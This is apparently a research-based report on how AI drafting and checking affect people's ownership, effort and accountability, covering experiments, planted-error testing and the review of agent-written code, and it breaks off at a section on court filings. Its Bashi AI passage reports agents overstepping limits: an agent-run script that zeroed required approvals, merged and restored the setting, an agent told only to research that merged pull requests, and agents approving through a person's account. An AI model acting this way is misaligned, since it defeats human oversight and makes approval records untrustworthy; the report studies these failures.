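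People who prepared with AI later wrote more complete answers, by 3.65 percentage points on average, but felt moderately less ownership of their preparation, by 0.42 standard deviations. Ownership was lower with either kind of organised analysis than with the plain chatbot. The results include fewer than half of the people who entered the study, and completion rates differed between the groups, so the comparison may be somewhat skewed.

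The participants who directed the analysis step by step felt no more ownership of it than those who received it finished, so steering an agent may not make its report feel like one's own.

Interviews in *Not a Collaborator or a Supervisor, but an Assistant* (2025) suggest that contact with the raw material strengthens a sense of ownership. One researcher said that analysing her data herself made her feel more ownership of the findings. The same may well be true of a manager who reads the customer complaints behind a report, but there seem to be no experiments on business reports, forecasts or financial analyses.

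### Control, knowledge and effort

In Pierce and colleagues' theory, a sense of ownership comes from control, knowledge and effort. Delegation usually reduces all three together, so it is hard to tell which one matters. A few of these studies help to separate their effects.

Effort is only part of the explanation. In Joshi and Vogel's experiment, people who wrote a story-length prompt typed about as many words as people who wrote the story, yet their ownership score was 1.66 points lower. They had not chosen the final words, and the software let them generate the story only once. Among Pinto and colleagues' students, those who spent more hours on the assignment reported slightly more ownership, but the relation was too weak to distinguish from chance.

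The results on control seem to conflict. Draxler and colleagues found that people who had more influence over a text felt more ownership of it, but Ma and colleagues' participants felt equally in control in all four groups and still felt less ownership when they used AI. This is probably because people can control the direction of a piece of work without controlling its content. For example, someone who decides which questions an agent should answer directs the report without writing any of it.

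People can, however, feel ownership of work they didn't write themselves. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe one AI-assisted task that felt like their own and one that did not. People didn't feel that work was theirs when they had only approved it, but did when they had led the work, gone back and forth with the AI or rewritten its output. Some felt strong ownership of things they couldn't have made without AI, because the vision was theirs. The survey was exploratory and relied on people's own explanations, which may be wrong.

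Respondents also felt less ownership of output they did not understand, which fits the role of knowledge in the theory. Among 33 students, Pinto and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 (where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one) between the share of the agent's code that students had read and their sense of owning it. Because the sample was so small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. The paper also tested many other relations without correcting for the number of tests.

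Even if the correlation is real, students may have read more of the code because they already felt it was theirs. Confidence could also explain both the reading and the sense of ownership, since students who trusted their own programming skills reported more ownership and may have found the code easier to read.

### Whether people take less care

Employers who worry about ownership usually assume that people look after what feels like theirs. Pierce and colleagues speculated along similar lines. The idea is plausible, but none of these studies tests it directly. A proper test would change how much people feel they own a piece of work, then measure how well they check or repair it.

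Researchers have found that people know less about work they did with AI. In Bergh and colleagues' experiment, students answered questions about their tasks without seeing their code. Those who had used ChatGPT scored 41 per cent, while the others scored 53 per cent. The gap was about the same two days later. Right after the session, 48 per cent of the ChatGPT group could accurately recall a line they had submitted, compared with 85 per cent of the others.

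In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues had 69 students, researchers and professional developers do one coding task with AI and one without. They measured "code ownership" by whether participants could answer questions about their own code, not by how they felt about it. The median score was 87.5 per cent with AI and 100 per cent without. After adjusting for differences such as experience and task, AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points.

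This is a modest loss, given that participants with AI also completed far more of the task. The loss was much larger on the exercise where AI helped most, writing a set of tests from scratch. The average there fell from 93 per cent to 55 per cent, although only 12 master's students did it.

Ownership and knowledge therefore both tend to fall with AI use, but this doesn't show that feeling less ownership causes people to learn less. Bergh and colleagues treat both as signs that students were less engaged. Their ChatGPT group also spent about 16 minutes on the tasks rather than 24, and the shorter time alone may explain why they remembered less.

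People can also feel more ownership of code without knowing it better. In 14 of Pinto and colleagues' pairs, one partner had saved more of the changes, and that partner generally felt more ownership of the code but did not report knowing it significantly better. The student who described themselves as the engineer was on a team that added about 57,000 lines of filler that the application never used, while trying to reach the size target.

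The closest evidence for a link between ownership and care comes from research on goals. Ma and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Chi and colleagues, which found that AI-written goals were better at first but reduced people's ownership, commitment and follow-through. This is consistent with people neglecting what doesn't feel like theirs. But all three fell together, so something else about the AI-written goals, such as a poor fit with the person's life, could have caused the neglect.

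A strong sense of ownership can interfere with checking. Joshi and Vogel describe earlier research on collaborative writing, in which writers thought a partner's edits made their text worse but their own edits improved the partner's text. Someone who feels that an AI's report is theirs may defend its mistakes in the same way.

The assumption would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could vary the length of the prompt, which is known to change people's sense of ownership, plant errors in the AI's output and count how many each group finds. They would also have to measure how well people know the text, because a longer prompt could improve checking by making them think harder about the content. Until someone does this, a lack of felt ownership is best treated as a warning that a person may not know the work, though they are still responsible for it. It is better to check what they know than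 to ask how much ownership they feel.

### What a person can do

Some steps have good evidence that they preserve the feeling of ownership, and others make more sense as ways to keep or test knowledge.

| Step | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Write the first draft and let the AI revise it | Ownership fell most when AI did the drafting (Gero and colleagues) | Good for ownership of essays |
| Put the structure and main points in the instruction | Longer prompts raised ownership (Joshi and Vogel) | Good for short stories, untested for reports |
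| Rewrite the output | People said that rewriting kept the work theirs (Wei and colleagues) | Weak, because it rests on what people say |
| Read all of the output | Students who read more felt more ownership (Pinto and colleagues) | Weak for ownership, but essential for finding errors |
| Explain the work unaided | Questions exposed gaps in knowledge (Martin-Lopez and colleagues) | Good as a test, untested as a remedy |
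| Direct the AI step by step | Ownership was no higher than with a finished analysis (Ma and colleagues) | One large experiment found no benefit |

Drafting probably does more for a sense of ownership than deciding the structure. Gero and colleagues found that people lost little ownership when AI helped them plan, so someone who plans alone and leaves all the writing to an agent may be keeping the part that matters less for ownership. Someone short of time could write the conclusions and recommendations themselves and delegate the rest. Deciding the structure first is still sensible, because a person who already knows what a report should contain is more likely to notice what the agent left out.

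Reading a large program may take more time than anyone has. The experience of Pinto and colleagues' students shows how quickly the output can exceed what a person can read. Someone who cannot read everything should ask the agent for less at once rather than skim a larger result.

The quickest way for a person to check whether they understood the work they read is to explain it. They close the AI tool, keep only the finished work open and answer questions about it. For a sales forecast, they might explain where the growth rate came from and which assumption would change the conclusion if it were wrong. If they can't, they should go back to the underlying data before sending the forecast. Explaining the work may also help them remember it, since research on learning suggests that people tend to retain information better when they have to recall it.

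A colleague or a language model can come up with the questions. Martin-Lopez and colleagues used a language model to generate questions about each participant's code, and gave participants up to 20 minutes to answer. They discarded 120 of the 1,170 questions as trivial or meaningless, so someone should review the model's questions before using them.

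## Keeping up human effort when an AI shares or checks the work

Someone who can explain a piece of work may still check it badly if they expect an AI to check it too. Psychologists call this social loafing, or putting less effort into a task because others share it. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) reviews research on human teams, where people loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when the task seems unimportant, when a colleague does it well, and when their own work duplicates the colleague's. Even if the task is important, the other conditions often apply to a person reviewing the output of a good AI agent.

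### Telling loafing from deference

Loafing differs from trusting a machine too much. Suppose an agent claims $75 for a meal and the receipt shows $60. A reviewer who loafs never opens the receipt, while one who defers to the agent sees the $60 and assumes the agent had a reason for the difference.

Skitka tested both kinds of failure in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students did a simulated flying task, half of them with an automated aid that announced when they had to act. The aid failed to announce six events that needed a response. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for those without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although they knew that their gauges were always right and that the aid was not always right.

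The students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. People can evidently rely on a machine more than their own opinion of it would justify.

| Measurement | If the person loafs | If the person defers |
|---|---|---|
| Time on task | Usually falls | May stay the same |
| Area inspected, or documents opened | Usually falls | May stay the same |
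| Errors the AI overlooked | Catches fewer | Catches fewer |
| Wrong answers from the AI | Accepts them without looking | Accepts them despite contrary evidence |

Counting the errors caught shows whether there is a problem. The other measurements help to explain it, though not always conclusively, partly because one failure can lead to the other. *Check the box!*, a study of personnel selection, gives a weaker feeling of responsibility for a shared task as one reason people over-rely on machines.

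The time people spend on a task can also be a misleading measure of their effort. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), 1,237 people did simple mental tasks. Those who used AI took as long as those who didn't, but reported less effort.

A cleaner test is to have the AI check the work only after the person has finished. There is then no answer to defer to, so if the person catches fewer errors, reduced effort becomes a much likelier explanation. (The employer has to rule out overload first.)

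### The circuit-board and recruiter experiments

Two older experiments shaped much of the discussion, though neither used a language model. Cymek and colleagues had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for defects. The images were blurred except for a small square that moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a student inspected and for how long. Half the students worked alone. The others believed they were double-checking a robot arm called Panda, whose marks already appeared on the boards. The marks were correct for the first 240 images but omitted five defects in the last 80.

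Both groups uncovered roughly 90 per cent of the image area, took similar amounts of time, and said they had tried hard and felt responsible. Yet students working alone found 4.2 of the five defects on average, while those with the robot found 3.3. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot looked at the images but paid less attention to what they saw.

That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The reported test seems to have been one-sided, and a two-sided test on the same figures would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance. Students who worked with the robot had also seen 240 images without an unmarked defect, and people often miss things they have learned not to expect, even when they work alone.

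In the other experiment, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, solely on the applicants' mathematical ability. Some recruiters received no AI advice. The others received advice from an AI that was right about 75, 85 or almost 100 per cent of the time, and they knew which. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

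| AI advice | Time per application | Recruiter's accuracy | AI's accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 seconds | 72% | |
| Weaker AI | about 30 seconds | about 75% | 75% |
| Better AI | about 19 seconds | about 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort than those with the weaker one, but not significantly less than those with no AI, so the weaker AI seems to have made people work harder. Dell'Acqua concludes that firms may sometimes do better with a worse AI, but the two AI groups' rates of correct decisions were too close to support this. The difference approached significance only on a scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence.

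The title is also slightly misleading. Recruiters who had fallen asleep and accepted every recommendation from the better AI would have scored 85 per cent. The actual recruiters scored about 11 percentage points lower because they overruled it in the wrong places, so poor judgement about when to intervene was as much a problem as lack of effort.

A reviewer who tries less as the AI improves may be responding sensibly to their incentives. If an agent makes an error in one task out of ten, a manager will probably notice when a reviewer approves everything. If it makes an error in one task out of a thousand, that reviewer looks much like a careful colleague. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who found that more reliable AI can make it harder to reward people for staying vigilant.

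### Language models and agents as partners

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could write and edit text, choose images and send messages. People with an AI partner made 73 per cent fewer direct edits to the text and delegated 17 per cent more of the work than those with a human partner.

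These people sent 56 per cent more messages, with a larger share about the task itself, and produced 50 per cent more ads per worker. Much of their effort had apparently moved from writing to directing, which an employer who counted only edits might mistake for loafing. Their ads had better text but worse images, and the two kinds of team did about equally well overall when Ju and Aral ran the ads on the social network X. The experiment had no group working alone, so it cannot show whether sharing the task reduced anyone's effort. Making ads is also a poor test of whether people catch serious errors.

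Studies of checking have found clearer problems, though mostly with people deferring to the AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether AI-written sentences were true. They relied too much on an AI assistant that gave its verdict and confidence, but not on one that gave only search results and relevant evidence. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment with 2,784 people, found that those sceptical of AI caught errors in its suggestions more reliably than those who favoured automation. An employer could therefore show reviewers the agent's evidence before its conclusion, and avoid leaving all the reviewing to people who favour automation.

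Some results suggest the opposite. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, a study of people who check each other's work, notes that a weak partner can lead people to try harder to compensate, as Dell'Acqua's weaker AI seems to have done. People may also feel more responsible when working with an AI than with another person. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found this with imagined loan decisions in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. However, feeling responsible does not guarantee careful work, as shown by Cymek's students, who also felt responsible.

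In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 18 pairs hold discussions with a voice agent. The pairs evaluated the agent more critically when it took part in their shared conversation than when each person consulted it privately. In private, people tended to use it to support their own side.

### When the machine checks the person

The best field evidence on people whose work a machine checks afterwards comes from professional tennis. From 2006, players could challenge an official's call, and a camera system called Hawk-Eye then showed whether the ball was in or out. Officials made their calls before seeing Hawk-Eye's result, so they could not defer to it. If they had started trying less hard, they should have made more mistakes.

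In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024, latest version November 2026), Almog, Gauriot and colleagues compared 109 matches played before review was introduced with 589 played after. For balls landing within 100 mm of a line, the error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance, but it gives no sign of loafing.

The kind of mistake did change. For balls that landed just out, within 20 mm of the line, officials wrongly called "in" 8.6 percentage points more often than before. For balls just inside it, they wrongly called "out" 4.1 percentage points less often. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, and if Hawk-Eye reverses it, the umpire has to decide whether to replay the point, which can start another argument. Almog and colleagues think officials were avoiding the mistake that was more awkward to have corrected. Office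 workers might likewise become more careful about whatever an AI checker tends to flag and less careful about the rest.

Tennis officials have an unusually strong reason to keep up their effort, because Hawk-Eye corrects them on a large screen in front of a crowd. Employees lack this reason when an AI quietly corrects their mistakes. Employers who add an AI checker should therefore let employees see what it corrected in their work, and keep the original version so that someone can judge its quality.

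### Holding people accountable

Holding people accountable for their checking sometimes helps. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, found that participants made fewer errors with an automated aid if they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but only if they were not held accountable.

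Professional pilots were harder to influence. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots in simulated flights and found that it made no significant difference. It probably added little because pilots answer for their flying every day. Pilots who said they already felt accountable double-checked the automation more, but they may have been more careful people.

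The form of accountability also matters. In their research review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that accountability encourages careful thinking mainly when people learn about it before they form an opinion and don't know the audience's views. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about both accuracy and how the person reached the decision. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

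People who know what their audience wants to hear can just say it. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla raise a similar concern in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* about managers who expect an algorithm's advice to be valued by the people they report to. A reviewer whose boss constantly praises the company's new agent may find it safer to approve its work. Making people accountable only after they have made a decision can lead them to defend that decision, even if they have begun to doubt it.

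Tetlock and Mellers warn in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* that holding people accountable for their decision process can turn into a bureaucratic ritual, in which they put their energy into looking rigorous. For example, a reviewer can learn to fill in a checklist well without opening a file. In a forecasting study, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, people accountable for both process and results were more accurate than those accountable for process alone.

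A reasonable compromise for reviewers of an agent's work is to announce that someone will pick a few approvals at random each week and ask the reviewer what they looked at and why they accepted the work. The person asking should know the work and should not reveal beforehand whether they think the agent was right. The employer can judge reviewers' results using planted errors, which are fairer than real failures because the employer knows that each one was there to find.

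### Measuring effort with planted errors

Researchers have planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients to test the doctors who check them, and an employer can use the same method:

1. Collect mistakes that the agent or its users have really made, and divide them into two sets of similar difficulty.
2. Tell reviewers that planted errors will appear from time to time, but not where. This may make them more careful than usual, so the results will probably be flattering.
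3. Have someone outside the review keep a list of the errors and remove any that get through before the work takes effect.
4. Run the review with and without the AI check during the same weeks, and swap the two sets of errors halfway through. Otherwise a busy week or a harder set could look like loafing.
5. Record the time spent, the files opened and the false alarms, as well as the errors caught.

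Suppose reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors when they work alone. Their employer then adds an AI check that runs after they finish, and they catch only 11 of 20 themselves. The drop suggests that they are leaving some of the work to the AI, since they can't be deferring to an answer they haven't seen.

Twenty errors per condition are too few to confirm this. If the AI check made no difference, a gap of five or more in either direction would appear about 18 per cent of the time. The true effect could be anything from a slight improvement to a fall of nearly 50 percentage points. An employer would need about 50 errors in each condition to have a good chance of detecting a real fall of this size, and more if the errors all went to two or three reviewers. A test this small also gives almost no information about any individual, so disciplining someone for missing two errors out of four would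 be unfair.

Even if the fall is real, the combined system may be better than the reviewers alone. The reviewers missed four of the 20 errors when they worked alone and now miss nine, so the combination does better if the AI catches at least six of those nine. The AI's overall catch rate doesn't show whether it does. If an AI catches 14 of the 20 errors, but those include all 11 that the reviewers found, the combination catches only 14, two fewer than the reviewers caught alone. The employer has to compare the errors one by one and give more weight to those that would do the most damage.

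In Skitka's study, students with the aid missed more of the events it overlooked than students without it, but they responded correctly to more events overall, an average of 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7. An employer with similar results could reasonably accept some loafing. But it should not tell customers that a person and an AI each check the work thoroughly. It also needs a plan for days when the AI check is unavailable, because the reviewers may still catch only 11 errors in 20.

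## Approving code that an agent wrote

Many software teams already require a colleague to sign off on a change to a program before it takes effect. Agents now write many of these changes. Because the systems that store code also log each approval, there is more evidence about people signing off on an agent's work in software than in most professions.

### One change from task to deployment

Suppose the university's enrolment service rejects surnames that contain an apostrophe, and the head of student systems asks a coding agent to fix the fault. The agent edits a copy of the code and saves its edits as a commit, a snapshot labelled with an author and a message. It then opens a pull request, a proposal to add its commits to the shared code. Automated checks run, usually tests the team wrote earlier. A reviewer looks at the changed lines and approves them, comments or asks for changes. Merging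 adds the commits to the main branch, the official version of the code, and deployment puts that version into service.

Farrag and Saber divide this process into nine events. Their study, published in August 2026 and revised in September, compares 121 documents covering four coding tools, the controls on the platform where those tools work, and the contracts of seven providers. For GitHub's Copilot agent, the events look roughly like this:

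| Event | Who acts | Who checks | What GitHub records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning the task | A person with permission to change the code | Nobody | The assignment |
| Planning | The agent | A person may read the plan, but nothing waits for them | The plan, in the agent's session |
| Writing the change | The agent | Nobody yet | A commit with the agent as author and the person as co-author |
| Opening the pull request | The agent | Nobody yet | The pull request |
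| Running the checks | Automated tests | By default, a person must first click a button | The result of each run |
| Reviewing | A person or another AI | The reviewer | A comment, if the reviewer submits one |
| Approving | Someone other than the person who assigned the task | The approver | The account, the version and the time |
| Merging | A person | The approver, if the team requires approval | The merge |
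| Deploying | The team | Named reviewers, if the team has set this up | Their approval |

GitHub does not count an approval from the person who gave the agent the task. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) explains why this rule is debatable. If the agent is the author, the person who instructed it is an independent reviewer, but if the agent is a tool, that person is approving their own work. GitHub's rule is safer because someone who wrote a vague instruction is unlikely to notice what it left out.

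The rule matters only if the team requires approvals. Of the 15 controls in the study that can hold up a change, 13 are optional in some way, because a team has to turn them on, can turn them off or can let some people bypass them. One example is the click required before the automated checks run. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that this click protects passwords and other secrets the checks may have access to, but administrators can now remove the requirement to save time. Where it remains, a person can still click without reading anything.

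Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, offers a product that approves code changes itself. The customer sets a risk limit, and the product rates each change and approves those within the limit, unless another AI reviewer has found something that needs a person. GitHub introduced a similar feature on 1 September 2026. According to *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), Copilot's approvals can count towards the number a project requires. The feature is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files, such as documentation.

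### What the contracts ask for

Cursor's terms make users responsible for evaluating its suggestions, and no clause mentions the Cursor product that does the evaluating. Farrag and Saber object that the documented record doesn't distinguish the product's approval from a person's, so nobody can tell from it whether the customer evaluated anything. They do not call the arrangement a contradiction, since a customer who delegates the evaluation, even to Cursor, ordinarily remains responsible for it.

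The duty to check also varies between contracts from the same company. GitHub's terms for individuals require them to review, test and validate output before using it. Farrag and Saber found no such duty in the three GitHub documents for large customers that they searched, although those customers may have one under other agreements or general law.

In a May 2026 study of providers' terms, Treude found that customers can lose contractual protection by ignoring safeguards. OpenAI covers some business customers against legal claims over output, but not if they disabled or ignored its relevant filtering or safety features. Treude also notes that the products rarely mention these duties, and developers may see the terms only when they create an account. A reviewer can therefore approve an agent's code without knowing that the employer has promised to validate it.

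The platform's own records are also incomplete. GitHub's audit log keeps a record for 180 days that somebody submitted a review, but not whether the review was an approval. Farrag and Saber conclude that seven months after a merge, nobody could establish from the published record who endorsed it. That seems too pessimistic, because the pull request itself shows which account approved which version. What it can't show is whether the reviewer read the change, and this was equally true before agents existed. (Claims that documents are silent on something also need care. Later readers refuted five of the study's eight original claims of this kind, and the revised version corrects them.)

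### Approvals that an agent submitted

Even the name of the approving account can be misleading. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes 12 weeks at Bashi AI, a London start-up that makes credit-analysis software, where Manji is the technical lead. The company was preparing for a security audit and planned to use its approvals as evidence that a second person had accepted each change.

All 263 changes merged into the main branch from 3 October 2026, excluding a bot's routine updates, had passed the required check and had an approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of them, or 27 per cent, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji had made some of those decisions and left others to the agents, without recording which. Of the 71 changes, 57 also showed signs that an agent had helped to write them, so agents had helped both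 to write and to approve changes that appeared to have been written by one person and approved by another.

An agent that uses an administrator's account can also switch off the controls on its own work. On 29 September, a script run by an agent set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. On 14 October, an agent merged seven linked changes in 58 seconds. An engineer had approved all seven, but each merge altered the next change, so six were merged in versions that nobody had approved and before their tests had started. The damage was limited because these merges went into a working copy, and the engineer approved the combined change before it reached the main branch.

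Telling agents to stay within limits did not reliably work. In August, an agent told to research and take no action merged two pull requests. Manji proposes giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from a list of people, but the company had not done this three days after the study ended. The evidence comes from one team of three, as described by the person who directed most of the agents, but any team whose agents use staff accounts has the same problem.

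### When changes arrive faster than anyone can read them

A person who makes every approval themselves may still lack the time to understand what they approve. Romanchuk and Bondar use the term "responsibility vacuum" for a decision that takes effect although nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. Their model compares two rates:

- **G** is the number of decisions that need approval in a given time.
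- **H** is verification capacity, the number that a reviewer can properly check in that time.

If an agent produces changes at a rate (G) no greater than the rate at which a reviewer can examine them (H), the reviewer can examine every change. As G rises above H, each change gets less attention. Once G exceeds H by some factor, τ (tau), the reviewer has too little time to understand each change, and approvals given without that understanding are ritual review. The value of τ depends on the difficulty of the changes, the reviewer's expertise and the tools available.

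Suppose agents at the university propose 60 changes a day, and the only reviewer can properly read 5, at an hour each. G is 12 times H, and the reviewer has three choices:

- Spread the five hours over all 60 changes, which gives each one five minutes.
- Read 5 properly and approve the other 55, so that 92 per cent of the changes go out unread.
- Approve nothing unread, so that the queue grows by 55 a day and reaches 1,100 after 20 working days.

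The university would need 12 such reviewers to keep up. A tool that doubled the reviewer's speed would still leave 50 of the 60 changes unread.

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding automated checks makes this worse. Reviewers who are short of time tend to look at the green ticks instead of the code, because ticks are much quicker to read. As more checks are added, reviewers read less code and gradually lose the habit. This is plausible, but a check that reliably catches one kind of fault also frees the reviewer to look for others.

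Romanchuk and Bondar's model is an argument rather than a measurement, and they say it needs no empirical validation. Its most ambitious claim, that review stops working altogether past a threshold, doesn't follow from the arithmetic, since a reviewer who reads five changes properly has still checked those five. The model also assumes that the organisation wants an individual approval for each change, values speed over careful checking, and has nobody responsible for changes as a batch. An organisation can alter any of these conditions, though usually with some trade-off.

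### What repositories show

Some companies' output has grown enough to make the problem the model describes realistic. Anthropic reports that its merges per day have grown more than tenfold. But changes written by humans also go unreviewed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that, in an average project, 34.5 per cent of merged agent changes and 30.5 per cent of merged human changes had not been reviewed by a person.

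People review agents' changes differently from those written by humans. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared agent and human pull requests in the same repositories. Among those with a recorded review, people took part in reviewing about 42 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 47 per cent of the humans'. But people were the only reviewers for 8 per cent of the agents' pull requests, compared with 25 per cent of the humans'. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, so part of what looks like review is further delegation. These figures don't count anyone who read a change without commenting.

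Other evidence suggests that reviewers do not approve everything agents write. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises a study of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that in five repositories, maintainers merged 41 per cent of agents' pull requests and 80 per cent of people's. The difference arose at approval, since maintainers merged about 95 per cent of approved changes from each group.

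A refusal doesn't prove that anyone read the code carefully, though. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes research in which reviewers had abandoned many of the agents' rejected pull requests. In one of the five repositories in *Merged, Not Measured*, maintainers merged a deletion submitted by a person, but the same deletion stalled at approval when a bot account submitted it.

Agents' changes need fixing after merging somewhat more often than people's. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed merged changes in popular open-source projects for 30 days. In that time, 3.7 per cent of agents' changes and 2.3 per cent of people's needed a fix that the researchers could link to them. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95 per cent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The agent that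 wrote the faulty change also opened the fix in about 70 per cent of cases. The data come from late 2024 to mid-2025, so current agents may well do better, and the study counts only faults that somebody noticed and fixed.

Volume probably matters more than this difference in quality. At these rates, a team that merges 5 human-written changes a day would need a fix about every nine days. If it switched to 60 agent-written changes a day, it would need about two fixes every day. That is roughly 19 times as many fixes, because the team would merge 12 times as many changes and each would be 1.6 times as likely to need a fix. At the software company Honeycomb, merges on peak weekdays rose from about 30 to 74 as AI came to write most of its new code, and incidents rose roughly in line with the number of changes.

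### The Linux kernel's rule

A small number of maintainers review code from thousands of contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Each contribution must carry a "Signed-off-by" line with a person's name. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this line, because only humans can legally make the certification it represents. The person who submits the code must review everything the AI generated, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. An AI assistant that finds a bug must never send anything itself. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the policy to a 2025 meeting where maintainers agreed that human accountability was not negotiable.

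Developers who sign off on code under the Developer's Certificate of Origin, reproduced in *Sign your work*, certify that they wrote it or otherwise have the right to submit it as open source, but not that it works. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* requires contributors to understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. If they can't, maintainers may reject the work without reviewing it in detail.

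These rules protect the maintainers' review time by making the submitter check the code first. They also make clear who is responsible for the contribution, though they can't stop someone from signing code they haven't read or from asking an agent to answer the maintainers' questions. The rules work partly because the kernel's maintainers can turn strangers away. A company that has told its staff to use agents will find it harder to refuse what those agents produce.

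### Four ways to approve

Teams can read every change, decide how much to read based on risk, make someone answerable for a batch of changes or a whole service, or rely on tests without reading the code. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) reports a survey of 242 people, mostly developers, who agreed almost unanimously that developers must be held accountable for an agent's mistakes. The sample was not representative, but the result suggests that few developers think any of these options relieves them of responsibility.

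**Reading every change** gives each one a reviewer who can explain it, and it spreads knowledge of code that people feel less ownership of when an agent wrote it. But the team can then release only as much as its reviewers can read, which may be right for a payment system. Reading alone also has limits. One of Manji's two engineers usually read a good part of each change but not every line, and both said their reviews had mattered when they tested the code against something outside it, such as real data. Requiring approval from a senior engineer, as Amazon does for some changes, brings more experience to the review, but it adds reading time only if the company takes other work away from that engineer.

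**Reading by risk** uses limited time better than reading at random. Ververs and colleagues studied early adopters of coding agents, who matched the depth of their reviews to the risk. Anthropic likewise tries to place people where their judgement matters most. Suppose three of the university's 60 daily changes are faulty. A reviewer who read five at random each day would come across a faulty one about once every four days. If the five riskiest included half the faulty changes, the reviewer would have the chance to catch an average of 1.5 a day in the same time.

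The risk of a change is hard to rate. A change that adds 1/0 to the enrolment code may be one line long and look harmless. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that most information available when a change was merged barely distinguished the changes that later needed fixing from those that didn't. The exception was the number of commits. Within a repository, a change with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a fix.

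**Owning a batch or a service** is Romanchuk and Bondar's suggested alternative. As with password resets, it suits changes that staff can quickly undo, and Honeycomb aims for something similar by keeping each failure easy to contain. Owning a batch or a service works less well for the irreversible decisions that Romanchuk and Bondar's model mainly addresses, since no one can take back student records that a faulty release has made public.

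Monperrus defends **relying on tests** in *The End of Code Review* (2026), arguing that agents can now meet every stated goal of code review faster than people can. Monperrus would keep human oversight for major design decisions, security-critical parts of regulated systems, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. This is reasonable for routine updates, but somebody has to recognise the exceptions, and an agent cannot easily flag a requirement it has never seen.

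Tests also cover only what someone thought to test. They would miss the 1/0 in the enrolment code if none of them reached that line. If the agent wrote the tests too, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. Test results can also be wrong. At Bashi AI, a script recorded four changes as passed when they had not, and an engineer found a test that passed in the official run but failed in three of five runs on their own machine.

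| Option | Where it fits | Signs of ritual review |
|---|---|---|
| Read every change | Few changes, or serious possible harm | Approvals come faster than anyone could read, and comments only repeat the test results |
| Read by risk | Many changes of mixed importance | Nearly everything gets a low rating, and nobody revises the ratings after a failure |
| Own a batch or service | Changes that the team can quickly undo | The owner can't say what changed this week and has never stopped a release |
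| Rely on tests | Routine changes to well-tested code | Staff rerun failed tests until they pass, and someone still signs each change unread |

Approving a change on a condition that nobody enforces is another warning sign. An engineer at Bashi AI approved two changes on condition that a related fault was fixed. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes went through without the fix. A reviewer who wants something fixed first should request changes instead of approving.

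The university could combine these options. Of its 60 daily changes, perhaps 40 are routine updates that can rely on tests, without a human signature that would imply someone had read them. Another 15 affect the ordinary working of the service, and the head of student systems can own them as a batch, provided staff can undo them within minutes. The last five affect who can enrol, what students pay or who can see their records, and the reviewer reads those in full. A sixth such change has to wait until the next day.

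## Signing court filings drafted with AI

Each software team decides for itself what an approval means, but a rule sets out what American lawyers certify when they sign a document for a federal court. A judge can punish a lawyer whose certification is false. Many lawyers now draft these documents with AI, which sometimes "hallucinates", or produces false material that looks genuine, such as a made-up quotation from a judge.

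### What the signature certifies

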